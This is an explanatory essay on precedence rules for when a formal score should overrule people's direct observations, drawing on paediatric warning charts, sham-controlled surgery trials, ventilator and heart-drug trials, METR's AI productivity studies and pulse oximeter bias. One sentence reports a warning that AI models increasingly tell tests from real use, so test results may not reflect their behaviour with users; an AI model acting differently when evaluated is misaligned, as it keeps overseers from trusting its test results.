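# When a formal score should overrule what people directly observe

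## The conflict between a score and what people see

Hospitals, auditors and developers of artificial intelligence (AI) often have both a score from a fixed procedure and the observations of people on the spot as evidence about the same thing. Many organisations write a *precedence rule* in advance, which sets out how to decide which to act on when the two disagree.

Nurses on children's wards in England keep a warning chart for each child. The version for ages one to four, NHS England's *National Paediatric Early Warning System Observation and Escalation Chart* (2023), covers breathing, oxygen level, heart rate, blood pressure and a few other signs. Nurses score each reading from 0 to 4 and add up the points. A total of 1 to 4 is the lowest level of concern, and 13 or more is an emergency. Suppose a two-year-old scores 2, but her mother insists that the girl is getting worse and is quieter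 than she has ever seen her. Going by the score alone, the nurse should repeat the readings within an hour.

The chart also includes a question for the parent: "How is your child different since I last saw them?" If the nurse takes the mother's answer to mean that the girl needs a clinical review, a doctor should come within 30 minutes, as for a score of 5 to 8. Staff follow whichever criterion calls for the strongest response, so a parent's answer can raise the level of response but not lower it. An *override* is any decision by a person to act against what the score recommends. A *one-way override* is a rule, like this one, that lets observation change the recommended response in only one direction. When NHS England launched the system, it promised in *New NHS warning system to spot deterioration in children’s health faster* (2023) that a parent's concern would escalate care immediately,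 whatever the other readings. Escalation under the chart is less automatic than that, because the nurse still has to judge what the parent's words mean.

### The basic terms

The *outcome* is what the decision should bring about or prevent, in this case the girl's collapse. Medicine defines it more strictly. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *BEST (Biomarkers, EndpointS, and other Tools) Resource* (2016), a glossary from the US drug regulator and the US medical research agency, limits a clinical outcome to how a person "feels, functions or survives". A *formal measurement*, or score, is the result of a fixed procedure and scoring rule, such as the total on the chart, an audit rating, or an AI system's mark on a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method). *Direct observation* is what people on the spot see or report of outcomes, case by case, without a fixed scoring rule. The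 mother's remark is an example. Hospital staff also call their pulse and temperature readings "observations", but those are formal measurements.

A fast pulse does not itself harm the child. Staff measure it as a *proxy*, a stand-in for the outcome that is easier or quicker to measure. A proxy's usefulness depends on its *validity*, which is how well it tracks the outcome in the cases where people use it. *Reliability* is a separate property, which is how far repeated measurements, or different observers, agree on the same case. If two nurses both count 120 heartbeats a minute, the reading is reliable, but it may still be a poor guide to whether the child will collapse. Bracken, Lane and colleagues (2025) describe such a case in *Assessing the performance of paediatric early warning scores to predict critical deterioration*. As a child enters the late stage of shock, a racing heart and rapid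 breathing may settle, so the score can improve shortly before the child collapses, even though every nurse who took the readings would agree on them.

A *miss* is a real problem that goes unflagged, and a *false alarm* is a flag where there is no problem. Parents make both errors when judging whether their child is severely ill. In *Parental Ability to Identify Severe Illnesses in Their Children*, Pöyry, Turunen and colleagues (2026) asked the parents of 2,375 children at a Finnish emergency department how worried they were, before a doctor had seen the child. Of these children, 567 were severely ill, meaning, for example, that they needed surgery or more than 24 hours in hospital. The parents of 91.0% of the severely ill children reported moderate or high worry, leaving about 50 misses. But only 17.5% of the 1,808 mildly ill children had parents who were not worried, so there were nearly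 1,500 false alarms.

Those figures imply that about 26% of the worried parents' children were severely ill, compared with 24% of all the children in the study. The doctor therefore learned almost nothing from a parent's worry, presumably because most parents who take a child to hospital are worried. The absence of worry was a little more informative, since about 14% of the unworried parents' children were severely ill.

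To turn a count of failures into a rate, you need the *denominator*, the number of cases in which a failure could have occurred. Using the wrong denominator does as much damage as leaving it out. HealthDay's *Parents' 'Gut Feelings' Best Help Doctors Detect And Treat Serious Illness* (2026) reported that children were seriously ill 90% of the time if their parents had clear or strong concerns. But the 91% in the Finnish study is the share of severely ill children whose parents had such concerns. A hospital that based its rule on the news story would expect nine out of ten worried parents to be right, but only about one in four were.

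### What people mean by "observation"

When people say that observation contradicts a score, they may mean any of three things by "observation". It may be the outcome itself, such as when a child stops breathing. It may be an observer's impression, such as a mother's sense that her daughter is getting worse. Or it may be a second-hand report, such as a night nurse's note that the mother was concerned.

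Only the outcome automatically overrules the score, since the score exists to predict it, and one bad outcome does not refute a score that misses a known share of cases. An impression is also a prediction, and should be judged as the score is, by its record of misses and false alarms. The FDA-NIH glossary makes a related distinction. It recognises measures based on reports by parents and other lay observers, such as a log of seizures, but excludes medical judgement and interpretation from them. A mother who writes down three seizures since lunch is reporting events that someone else could have counted. If she says that her child is "getting worse", she is interpreting, perhaps correctly, and nobody can check the claim without examining the child.

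Second-hand reports lose more information. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collects reports of harm from people who take medicines and from the companies that make them. FDA's *Drug Adverse Event Overview* explains that a report doesn't require proof that the drug caused the harm, and that the number of reports depends on factors such as publicity and how long the drug has been on the market. FDA notes elsewhere that the consumer and the company can both report the same event. The agency concludes that the reports cannot be used to estimate how often the harm occurs. They can still alert it to a harm that no trial looked for.

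### What people mean by a "score"

Formal measurements differ just as much. The ward chart's score is a proxy for one child's condition. Bracken and colleagues tested a draft of the national score on records from Alder Hey, a children's hospital in Liverpool, comparing 250 children who deteriorated critically with 500 similar children who did not. Critical deterioration meant an unplanned move to intensive or high-dependency care, with organ support within 12 hours. With a cut-off of 5 points, the score flagged 84% of the children who deteriorated and wrongly flagged 17% of the others. A total of 2 is therefore reassuring about the girl on the ward, but about one in six of the children who deteriorated also stayed below the cut-off.

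An audit gives a whole organisation a pass or a fail. An inspector might check whether nurses filled in their charts on time and pass any ward where they did so in 95% of cases. This audit checks whether staff followed the procedure but doesn't count how often children collapse, so a ward could pass every year despite repeated collapses.

A controlled comparison of outcomes is much stronger evidence. Researchers randomly assign some patients or hospitals to get a treatment or tool, leave the rest with usual care, and count what happens to both groups. Bracken and colleagues describe EPOCH, the largest such trial of a children's warning score, which covered 21 hospitals in seven countries. It found no statistically significant difference in deaths between the hospitals that used the score, Bedside PEWS, and those that carried on as before. Yet in the Liverpool records, the same score was very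 good at distinguishing the children who would deteriorate from those who would not. Both findings can be true, because a warning can save a child only if a team comes and can do something useful, and deaths among children in hospital are so rare that even a large trial can miss a modest benefit. Someone who defends a score by saying that "the evidence supports it" should therefore say whether the evidence is that it predicts well or that patients do better where staff use it.

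### Why a score should ever prevail

One reason to let a score overrule somebody who is looking at the patient is that the score can draw on the records of every ward at once. Alder Hey recorded 250 critical deteriorations in a year across ten wards, alongside 17,269 visits without one. That is about 1.4% of visits, or two events a month on an average ward, spread over all the shifts. No nurse could work out from so few cases which early signs matter, let alone how much weight each deserves.

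People also can't see the *counterfactual*, which is what would have happened without the treatment, tool or decision in question. Pöyry and colleagues note that most children with an acute illness get better by themselves. A doctor who gives such children a useless medicine will see nearly all of them recover, and may come to trust it. Treating more children won't correct the error, because the doctor still needs an untreated comparison group to see how many would have recovered without the medicine.

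Decision-makers also see an unrepresentative sample of outcomes, because they learn of some by chance and others through complaints. For example, Martha's Rule in England lets patients, families and staff call for an urgent review by a different team. NHS England's *1,000 NHS staff call Martha’s Rule helplines in first 18 months* reports a survey of 2,047 people in which only 32% had heard of the scheme, and people with higher education were four times more likely to know of it. A hospital that judged its wards by these calls would hear least from people who don't know they can call.

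There is some direct evidence that scores can judge risk more accurately than experienced staff. *Development and initial validation of the Bedside Paediatric Early Warning System score* (Parshuram, Hutchison and Middaugh, 2009) compared 60 children who went urgently to intensive care with 120 who did not. It measured accuracy as the chance that a randomly chosen sick child would rank above a randomly chosen stable one, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The score reached 0.91 and the nurses' own ratings of risk reached 0.84. The comparison was not quite fair, because the researchers had picked the score's items by studying these same children, which inflates its measured accuracy. The nurses had also rated the risk of cardiac or respiratory arrest, which is slightly different from the need for intensive care. However, they gave their ratings in retrospect, which ought to have helped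 them.

The argument against relying on the score is that it includes only what its designers chose. At Alder Hey, nurses recorded parental concern only once the other items had reached 3 points. If a parent worried about a child with a score of 2, nurses did not record the worry, so the hospital cannot learn from those records how often parents were right when they disagreed with a low score.

Parents' concern was fairly informative in an Australian health service that set out to record it whatever the score. Clinical staff were told to ask "Are you worried your child is getting worse?" before every set of readings after the initial assessment. Mills, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *When a parent is worried that their child is getting worse, listen!*, report that under 5% of the answers expressed concern. Of the children whose carers voiced concern, 6.9% went to intensive care, against 1.8%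 of the rest. In about 19% of cases the concern came before any abnormal reading, typically by more than seven hours. These parents' answers were far more informative than those of the Finnish parents, and the wording is a likely reason. A question about change lets parents use knowledge that the staff lack, whereas the answer to a question about worry mostly reflects the fact that the child is in hospital. Still, more than nine in ten of the children whose carers were concerned never needed intensive care. Also, only 24,239 of 73,845 eligible visits had any answer on record, according to HealthDay's *Caregiver concern can be key to identifying critical illness in hospitalized children* (2025), so the staff may have asked mainly about the children who already troubled them.

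Tests of AI systems have a similar gap. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a good test result may not show how they behave with users.

### The two cells in dispute

A score can be good or bad, and so can what people observe, which gives four combinations.

| | Observers see things going well | Observers see things going badly |
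|---|---|---|
| **Score is good** | Agreement: carry on | **In dispute.** Risk in trusting the score: false reassurance |
| **Score is bad** | **In dispute.** Risk in trusting the score: needless alarm | Agreement: act |

When a parent and a chart agree, they can still both miss the same illness, but there is no conflict for a precedence rule to settle. The girl with a score of 2 and a worried mother belongs in the top right cell. If the staff trust the score and the mother is right, the girl goes without treatment she needs. Such disputes are common among people who speak up. NHS England's *Martha's Rule* reports that in the year to May 2026, the warning score would not have triggered a response in 82% of the calls that concerned acute deterioration. Of those calls, 14% led to a transfer of care and 55% to some other change in treatment. But the figures leave out worried families who didn't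 call and low-scoring patients who stayed well, so they cannot show how often a low score is misleading.

A child with a heart defect whose oxygen level is always low is an example of the bottom left cell. Nurses using the chart are required to score the reading even if it is normal for that patient, so the total may stay high for weeks while the parents and nurses see a child who is her usual self. If staff trust the score, they will repeatedly review a child who is no worse than the day before. One such review is a small burden, but many lead to alarm fatigue, in which staff stop responding promptly to any alarm, including the true ones. Bracken and colleagues treat the choice of a cut-off as a balance between the danger of alarm fatigue and being prepared.

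The two disputes also call for different evidence. To trust a good score over a worried observer, we need to know how many real problems the score misses. To trust a bad score over a calm observer, we need to know what share of the score's flags are false alarms. A single "accuracy" figure gives neither number, and a score may deserve to prevail in one dispute but not the other.

Four questions come, in order, before deciding whether the score or the observations should prevail: can the observers see the effect they report, does the score still track the outcome, how do the observed failures weigh against the good test results, and do the people who overrule the score do better than it does? The answers help determine which rule to use, first for hospital warning scores and then for audits of organisations and releases of AI systems.

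## First check: can the observers see the effect they report?

The mother on the ward said that her daughter was getting worse. She could notice this because she knew what the girl had been like before. A surgeon who says that an operation works is making a harder claim, because it depends on how the patients would have done without it. Nobody sees that, so the surgeon can be right about every patient's condition and still be wrong about whether the operation helped.

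This check applies to claims that a treatment, tool or policy made things better or worse. If observers have no way to see such an effect, their number and confidence hardly matter, because the same thing may be misleading them all.

### How honest observers go wrong

Suppose a doctor gives injections for back pain. She asks her patients to rate their pain from 0 to 10 before the injection and again a month later, and most report less pain. The injection may be the reason, but something else could have caused some or all of the improvement.

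Some patients were going to get better anyway, as most children with an acute illness do.

Other patients have pain that never heals but goes up and down. They tend to see a doctor when it is at its worst, so the next reading will probably be lower. This is *regression to the mean*. When two readings are imperfectly correlated, the second tends to lie closer to the average than an extreme first one. *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* traces the idea to Francis Galton, who found over a century ago that tall parents have, on average, children shorter than themselves. If the two readings have the same average and the same spread, the formula is:

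expected second reading = mean + r × (first reading − mean)

Here r is the correlation between the readings. At 0, the first reading gives no information about the second, and at 1 it predicts the second exactly. (*Imprecision Can Promote Illusions of Understanding* gives the version for readings with different spreads, which multiplies r by the ratio of the two standard deviations.)

For the back-pain clinic, assume that people with this condition have an average pain score of 5, and that r is 0.5 for readings a month apart. A patient who comes in with a score of 8 is 3 points above the mean, so her expected score a month later is 5 + 0.5 × 3 = 6.5. Patients like her will therefore improve by 1.5 points on average even if the doctor does nothing. If r were 0.8, the expected score would be 7.4 and the improvement only 0.6 points, so a useless treatment looks better when the readings are less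 stable. People who score 2 on a good day can expect to get worse, to 3.5, but the doctor rarely sees this because they don't make appointments on good days.

*Scientific Misunderstanding* points out that how much regression we expect depends on which group we place the person in, because the formula uses that group's mean. If the patient with a score of 8 has a severe form of the condition, with an average score of 7, we should expect her next score to be 7.5. A doctor who doesn't know which group a patient belongs to cannot simply subtract the expected regression from the improvement.

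Managers face the same problem. *Implementation Science Workshop* discusses programmes for the patients who use the most health care. These patients will probably use less the following year anyway, so a programme that enrols them when their use is at its peak will seem to save money. A hospital that sends advisers to whichever ward had the most falls last month will probably see fewer falls there next month, whatever the advisers do.

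Patients may also report less pain because they expect the injection to help, or because they don't want to disappoint the doctor. This is usually called the placebo response. Researchers deal with it by giving some patients a *sham*, an imitation of the treatment without the part that is supposed to work, and by *blinding*, so that neither the patients nor the people assessing them know who received the real treatment. An untreated comparison group accounts for healing and regression but not for the placebo response, because its members know they received nothing and don't have the same expectations.

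Even a real improvement may not last. An injection could ease the pain for a month but leave the patient worse off after a year, when she may be seeing a different doctor.

The doctor needs a randomised comparison, blinded if possible and run long enough to measure the final outcome, because watching the patients more closely won't solve these problems.

### Cement for broken vertebrae

Vertebroplasty treats vertebrae fractured by osteoporosis, a thinning of the bones. The doctor injects bone cement into the vertebra through a needle. By 2009, doctors in the United States alone had performed tens of thousands of these procedures without any rigorous blinded trial against a placebo, according to the Johns Hopkins Arthritis Center. They had reason to believe in the treatment, since observational and unblinded studies suggested that it gave patients immediate and lasting relief, according to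 the American Academy of Family Physicians. *Efficacy and safety of vertebroplasty for treatment of painful osteoporotic vertebral fractures*, the plan for one of the later trials, mentions two studies that compared patients who accepted the treatment with patients who refused it. But patients who refuse a procedure may be in more or less pain than those who accept it, and they know they haven't been treated.

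Many of these fractures heal by themselves. In *INvestigational Vertebroplasty Efficacy and Safety Trial (INVEST)*, Gray, Jarvik and colleagues (2007) also suggested that the relief might be a placebo effect or might come from the local anaesthetic that doctors put on the bone before injecting the cement.

Two teams tested vertebroplasty against a sham procedure and published their results in the same issue of the *New England Journal of Medicine* in August 2009. In *A randomized trial of vertebroplasty for osteoporotic spinal fractures*, Kallmes, Comstock and colleagues (2009) randomly assigned 68 patients to vertebroplasty and 63 to a simulated procedure without cement. Neither the patients nor their assessors knew who had received which, according to Health Imaging's *NEJM*. Kallmes and colleagues reported that pain and disability improved by similar amounts in both groups.

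Rachelle Buchbinder of Monash University led the other trial, of 78 patients with fractures less than a year old. *Analysis of the most influential publications on vertebral augmentation* describes the sham. The doctor pushed a needle in as far as the lamina, the bony plate at the back of the vertebra, and tapped gently to imitate the real procedure. The team assessed pain, physical functioning and quality of life at one week and at one, three and six months, and found no significant advantage for vertebroplasty on any measure at any time. Both groups improved modestly, according to HCPLive's *Vertebroplasty not worthwhile for patients with osteoporosis?*

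Doctors who believed in vertebroplasty were right that their patients got better, but they would have seen much the same improvement after a sham procedure. We cannot tell from the two trials how much of the improvement was due to healing, regression to the mean, expectation or the anaesthetic, because neither included an untreated group. Both trials were also small. Buchbinder's team planned for 200 participants but enrolled 78. A trial of that size can easily miss a modest benefit, although it should have detected relief as striking as doctors had described.

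Defenders of the treatment replied that the trials had tested it on the wrong patients. Clark, Bird and colleagues (2015), in *Vertebroplasty for acute painful osteoporotic fractures (VAPOUR)*, pointed out that most of the fractures in both trials were well over six weeks old, whereas another randomised trial had suggested a benefit for recent ones. That trial was probably VERTOS II, a Dutch study that compared vertebroplasty with ordinary care and in which patients knew which treatment they had received. Firanescu, Lohle and colleagues (2011), in *A randomised sham controlled trial of vertebroplasty*, planned a successor, VERTOS IV, that added a sham procedure. VERTOS IV found no significant advantage in pain relief. Its patients could have had pain for somewhat longer before enrolling, so the two Dutch trials are not exactly comparable, but patients' expectations are an obvious explanation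 for the different results.

Clark's own trial, VAPOUR, did find a benefit over placebo. *Early Vertebroplasty for Severely Painful Acute Osteoporotic Compression Fractures*, a review by VAPOUR's investigators, compares the five blinded trials:

| Trial | Patients | Average age of fracture | Treated within 3 weeks | In hospital when enrolled | Cement per fracture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAPOUR | 120 | 2.6 weeks | 79% | 57% | 7.5 ml |
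| VERTOS IV | 180 | 6 weeks | 19% | 0% | 5.1 ml |
| Hansen | 46 | not reported | not reported | 0% | not reported |
| Buchbinder | 78 | 12 weeks | not reported | 0% | 2.8 ml |
| Kallmes | 131 | 18 weeks | 0% | 0% | 2.6 ml |

Early treatment may have made the difference, as the investigators argue, but VAPOUR's patients were also more often in hospital and received more cement, and a single trial of 120 people cannot separate these explanations. The case for vertebroplasty is weak for fractures that are months old, but the question is still open for very painful ones in the first three weeks. Settling it will take more blinded trials, because doctors will see the most healing in fresh fractures whatever they do.

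### Breath size on the ventilator

In acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS), the lungs become so inflamed that the patient may need a ventilator to breathe. Doctors traditionally set the ventilator to give large breaths, which helped keep the patient's blood gases close to normal. Some researchers suspected that these breaths were overstretching and injuring the lungs.

The ARDS Network, a group of American hospitals, tested this in *Ventilation with lower tidal volumes as compared with traditional tidal volumes* (2000). The researchers randomly assigned 861 patients to breaths of 12 or 6 millilitres per kilogram of predicted body weight. Of the patients given larger breaths, 39.8% died before they could go home breathing without help, compared with 31.0% of those given smaller breaths. The researchers stopped the trial early because of this difference. Patients given smaller breaths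 also spent an average of 12 of the first 28 days off the ventilator, compared with 10 for the others.

Yet for the first several days, the patients on smaller breaths appeared to be doing worse. They needed more oxygen and more pressure from the ventilator, according to Relias Media's *Ventilator Use in Acute Lung Injury and Acute Respiratory Distress Syndrome*. A doctor who switched a patient to larger breaths could expect better oxygen readings soon, but could not have seen that the change made death more likely.

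Deaths are easy to observe, so why didn't doctors notice that fewer patients died on smaller breaths? One reason is that most of them used large breaths and had nothing to compare them with. But even a doctor who tried both would have struggled. Suppose she treats 20 such patients a year. At the rates in the trial, she would expect about eight deaths with large breaths and six with small ones. Chance alone will often move the annual count by two or more, so she could watch for years without being able to tell the difference. Over many hospitals, the same difference amounts to one death for every eleven or so patients. (Trials that stop early for benefit tend to exaggerate it, so the true figure may be less dramatic.)

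The oxygen readings in this case were accurate formal measurements, but it was a mistake to treat them as a guide to survival. A precedence rule should therefore specify the outcome it is meant to protect. If the rule is only that "measured improvement" prevails, clinicians could cite it to justify the larger breaths.

### Programmers who felt faster

Early signs can mislead people in offices too. UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases* describes a study by Fiona Chen and James Stratton of more than 700 software companies. After the companies introduced AI agents for programming, they produced 30% more lines of code. But their rate of completing tasks and major features didn't change significantly, and proposed code changes took 49% longer to get through review. Programmers could see the extra code they produced, but the delay fell partly on their colleagues. The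 companies chose when to adopt the agents, so this is weaker evidence than a randomised trial.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, ran such a trial on individual programmers, described in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). The researchers recruited 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The developers listed real tasks they wanted to do, such as fixing bugs, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly chose whether to allow AI on each task, and allowed it on 136 of the 246. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and the models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

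Before starting, the developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%. Afterward, they estimated that it had cut it by 20%, but tasks with AI actually took 19% longer. Expert forecasts were even further off, with economists predicting a time saving of 39% and machine-learning specialists 38%. The 19% figure corrects for the tasks with AI happening to be slightly harder. Without the correction, the gap was 34%.

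The developers judged time fairly well in general. Their predictions of how long individual tasks would take had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, both with and without AI. But they misjudged the difference that AI made, and no developer ever did the same task both ways. The trial also relied on hours the developers reported themselves. It reached a different answer because it randomly assigned tasks to be done with or without AI, which allowed a comparison that no developer could make from memory.

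Screen recordings offer some clues about why the developers felt faster. With AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing instructions, waiting for the AI and checking its work. Some said working with AI took less effort, which they could easily have mistaken for less time, though Becker and colleagues found the evidence for this unclear. The researchers thought several causes had probably combined to slow the developers down, including their deep knowledge of their own projects and the unreliability of the AI's code.

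The programmer Simon Willison, in a blog post with the same title as the paper, suspected that most of the developers were still learning to use the tools. More than half had never used Cursor, and the one developer who had used it for over 50 hours did get faster. Nate Rush, one of the researchers, replied that earlier studies had found gains among people with no more experience than these developers. He also pointed out that using AI for a long time might make developers worse at working without it, which would make AI look more helpful even if it were no better.

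The trial's result may not apply to other settings. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, a reanalysis, assumes that the effect of AI varies between settings as much as effects do in medical and economic trials. On that assumption, repeat trials could find that developers take anywhere from 55% less time to 193% more with AI, and the probability that AI slowed developers on average is only 66% to 79%. The trial is therefore weak evidence about programmers in general but much better evidence that these 16 people misjudged the effect on their own work. The trial's 95% confidence interval ran from 2% to 39% more time, and even at 2% their estimate would have been wrong by 22 percentage points.

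### How the trial lost its authority

METR started a larger study in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. In February 2026, Becker, Rush and colleagues announced in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that the study's data were unreliable. More developers were refusing to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off some others.

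Between 30% and 50% of the developers who did take part told METR (2026) that they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One said he avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Leaving out such tasks can hide AI's benefit. Suppose AI halves the time on five of a developer's ten tasks and makes no difference to the rest. If he withholds those five, a trial of the remaining tasks will find no effect, however carefully the researchers run it. Some developers also ran several AI agents at once or did other work while they waited, which made it hard to tell how long each task had taken.

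The raw results had nevertheless moved towards a benefit. Returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. New developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR concluded that AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, and that its figures probably understated the speed-up.

That conclusion relied partly on conversations with developers, which the first trial had shown to be unreliable evidence. It was still reasonable, because the tools had improved, the estimates had shifted in the same direction as the developers' accounts, and the main flaw in the data would tend to hide a gain. The developers' refusal to work without AI is a little more informative than their opinions about speed, because refusing cost them money, but someone might refuse simply because the work is more pleasant with AI.

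The 19% slowdown describes experienced developers using the tools of early 2025, so it is a bad argument against a programmer using a model from late 2026. The reason for doubting people's estimates of their own speed has held up better. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026. The median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how the question was worded. Speed can rise much more than value because people may use AI for jobs they would not otherwise have bothered with, such as building an elaborate chart. METR looked closely at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could examine public work by only two of them, and judged that both had overstated the gain.

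Estimates within AI companies can be higher still. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that in informal polls in October 2026, staff at the AI company Anthropic estimated that its latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR, which had spent about eleven weeks examining the company's data, considered the polls very weak evidence. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The polls cannot replace this estimate because they concern how fast individuals work, not how fast the company improves its models. But outsiders cannot fully check METR's estimate either, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October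 2026* (2026).

METR has since tried a design that makes it harder to withhold tasks by giving everyone the same one. In the pilot study in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a program run faster, and the researchers randomly gave each person either a newer AI model, Fable 5, or an older one, Opus 4.6. People with the newer model needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because nobody worked without AI, the study measures the gain from one model to the next, not the gain from using AI at all.

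### When plain observation is enough

Some effects are so large and quick that people can see them without a trial. Examples in *When are randomised trials unnecessary?* (Glasziou, Chalmers and colleagues, 2007) include insulin for diabetes and stitches for large wounds. As a rule of thumb, the paper proposes that the difference between treated and untreated cases should have a less than 0.01 probability of arising by chance, and that the *rate ratio* (the rate of change with the treatment divided by the rate without it) should be above about ten.

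One case from Glasziou and colleagues is a child with a bead stuck in one nostril. The mother closes the other nostril and blows into the child's mouth, and the bead comes out within ten seconds. If the bead had been stuck for two hours, it had stayed in place for 720 periods of ten seconds. They count those zero successes as half a success, to avoid dividing by zero, and get a ratio of 1 ÷ (0.5 ÷ 720) = 1,440. The chance of the bead coming out by itself in the ten seconds after the mother blows is about 1 in 720. A birthmark that had not changed for ten years and faded within three months of laser treatment gives a ratio of 80. Surgery for severe heartburn reduced the share of patients with abnormal test results from 95% to 5%, a ratio of about 20.

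The threshold of ten comes partly from simulations, which suggested that only an implausibly large hidden difference between treated and untreated patients could produce a ratio beyond 5 to 10. The ratios were only about 2 in the observational studies that badly misled doctors about hormone replacement therapy and beta-carotene.

Glasziou and colleagues call the rule's threshold a matter of judgement and ask for more research on it. They warn that people report successes more readily than failures, and in the only case series they found, the mother's technique worked for 15 of 19 children. They add that a large ratio can show that heartburn surgery works, but that it would take a randomised trial to show that surgery works better than drugs.

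The ratio for a single case also depends on how long the problem had lasted. If the bead had been stuck for a day, the same puff of air would score 17,280 without being any more effective. A more serious problem is that the arithmetic makes no allowance for expectation. Suppose a patient's back has hurt steadily for 18 weeks, the average age of the fractures in Kallmes's trial, and the patient feels better within a day of vertebroplasty. After 126 days without improvement, the ratio is 252, and the probability of relief on that day by chance is 1 in 126, or just under 0.01. The case passes both parts of the rule, yet patients in the trial improved by a similar amount after a sham. Glasziou and colleagues would presumably answer that pain fluctuates and that their rule works best for stable conditions. But patients and doctors may sincerely believe that a fluctuating pain has been steady,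 so it would be safer to apply the rule only to outcomes that expectation cannot change, such as whether the bead is still in the nose.

The rule also cannot be used to dismiss effects that fall short of it. In the ARDS trial, the ratio of the two death rates was only about 1.3. Most effects that hospitals, auditors and software companies argue about are probably closer to 1.3 than to ten, and for those they need a comparison group.

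### A checklist for judging an observer's report

A report that fails these questions may still be a good reason to investigate. It should not overrule a sound comparison of outcomes.

- Does the observer claim to have seen a condition or an effect? "She is worse today" needs only a record of how often such reports are right. "The new drug made her worse" needs the rest of this list.
- What usually happens to similar cases that are left alone?
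- Why did people act when they did? If they acted because things were at their worst, expect some improvement from regression alone.
- Could hope, effort or politeness have changed the report, and did the person making it know who had received the treatment?
- Has the observer seen the final outcome, or only something that comes before it?
- How many comparable cases without the treatment has the same observer followed, and would that be enough to notice a difference of the size in question?
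- Is the change at least tenfold, rapid, and in something that was stable beforehand and that expectation cannot affect? If so, observation may be enough.
- If a trial contradicts the observer, did it cover the same kind of case and the current version of the treatment or tool, and did people withhold the cases in which they expected it to help most?

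## Second check: does the score still track the outcome?

Even when observers fail the first check, the score should overrule them only if it is itself a valid guide to the outcome. The ARDS patients' oxygen readings were not a valid guide to survival.

A score can be invalid because it measures the wrong thing, is less accurate for some people than for others, or leaves out part of what matters. It can also start out valid but stop tracking the outcome once somebody rewards people or machines for raising it.

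### Heart drugs that improved the wrong number

Many people who survive a heart attack have extra heartbeats that start in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers. By the 1980s cardiologists knew that patients with many of these beats were more likely to die suddenly. They also had drugs that suppressed the beats and portable recorders that counted them. Many doctors prescribed the drugs and took a lower count as a sign that the patient was safer.

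The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether the drugs saved lives. Echt, Liebson and colleagues (1991) gave the results for two of them in *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo*. Patients first took a drug openly, and the researchers randomised only those whose extra beats it had suppressed. By the formal measurement, then, the treatment had already worked in everyone who entered the comparison. Over the next ten months, on average, this is what happened:

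| Deaths | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| From irregular heartbeat | 43 | 16 |
| From other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| From other causes | 3 | 5 |
| All | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

That is about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. The researchers stopped this part of the trial early, which may exaggerate the difference, but chance alone would very rarely produce a difference this large.

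The extra beats predicted death well but were a bad guide to treatment, perhaps because they are mostly a sign of a damaged heart. Suppressing them would then leave the damage in place. That would explain why the drugs didn't help, but not why they did harm. The harm probably came from both drugs slowing the heart's electrical signals, which can set off a fatal rhythm in damaged muscle. A count of extra beats on an ordinary day would not reveal that danger.

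Doctors could not have seen the harm either. A doctor with 20 such patients would expect one or two deaths in ten months with the drugs and about one without them, and would blame any death on the original heart attack. Both the doctors and the score were wrong, and only counting deaths in a randomised trial revealed the mistake.

The count of extra beats was still a reasonable way to find patients at high risk, but not to judge whether a drug was helping them. Because a score can be reliable for one decision and not another, a precedence rule should specify the decision for which the score prevails.

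### A device that is less accurate for some patients

A pulse oximeter is a clip that shines red and infrared light through a finger and estimates blood oxygen from how much of each gets through. Manufacturers calibrate this estimate by comparing volunteers' readings with blood samples. Skin pigment also absorbs light, so a calibration that is accurate for light-skinned volunteers may give readings that are too high on darker skin.

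*Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement* (Sjoding, Dickson and colleagues, 2020) compared oximeter readings with blood samples taken at almost the same time. Most doctors would find a reading of 92% to 96% acceptable. At the University of Michigan's hospital, the blood sample showed a true oxygen level below 88% for 88 of 749 such readings from Black patients (11.7%) and 99 of 2,778 from White patients (3.6%). In a second set of records, from 178 hospitals, the figures were 17.0% and 6.2%.

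If the Michigan hospital had calculated one error rate for everybody, the result would have been 5.3%. That is close to the rate for White patients, who provided most of the readings, and less than half the rate for Black patients.

The study is limited because it used records of patients who were ill enough to need blood samples, and because race is only a rough guide to skin colour. But the pattern held in both sets of records. Oxygen level is one of the items on the children's warning chart, so an oximeter that reads too high can also make the total score too low. The Michigan patients were adults, and the error in children may be larger or smaller. If a dark-skinned patient is struggling to breathe and the oximeter shows 94%, staff should not rely on the reading alone, and can take a blood sample to check it.

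The FDA warned in 2021 that oximeters may be less accurate on dark skin. Its 2013 guidance had asked manufacturers to test at least ten people, including at least two with dark skin, or 15% of the group if that was more. Testing two people shows very little about how a device will perform on millions, however many readings each provides. In January 2025, the FDA issued draft guidance that proposed testing at least 150 people across a standard range of skin tones. The proposal concerns what manufacturers submit to the agency, so hospitals still have to allow for errors in the devices they already own.

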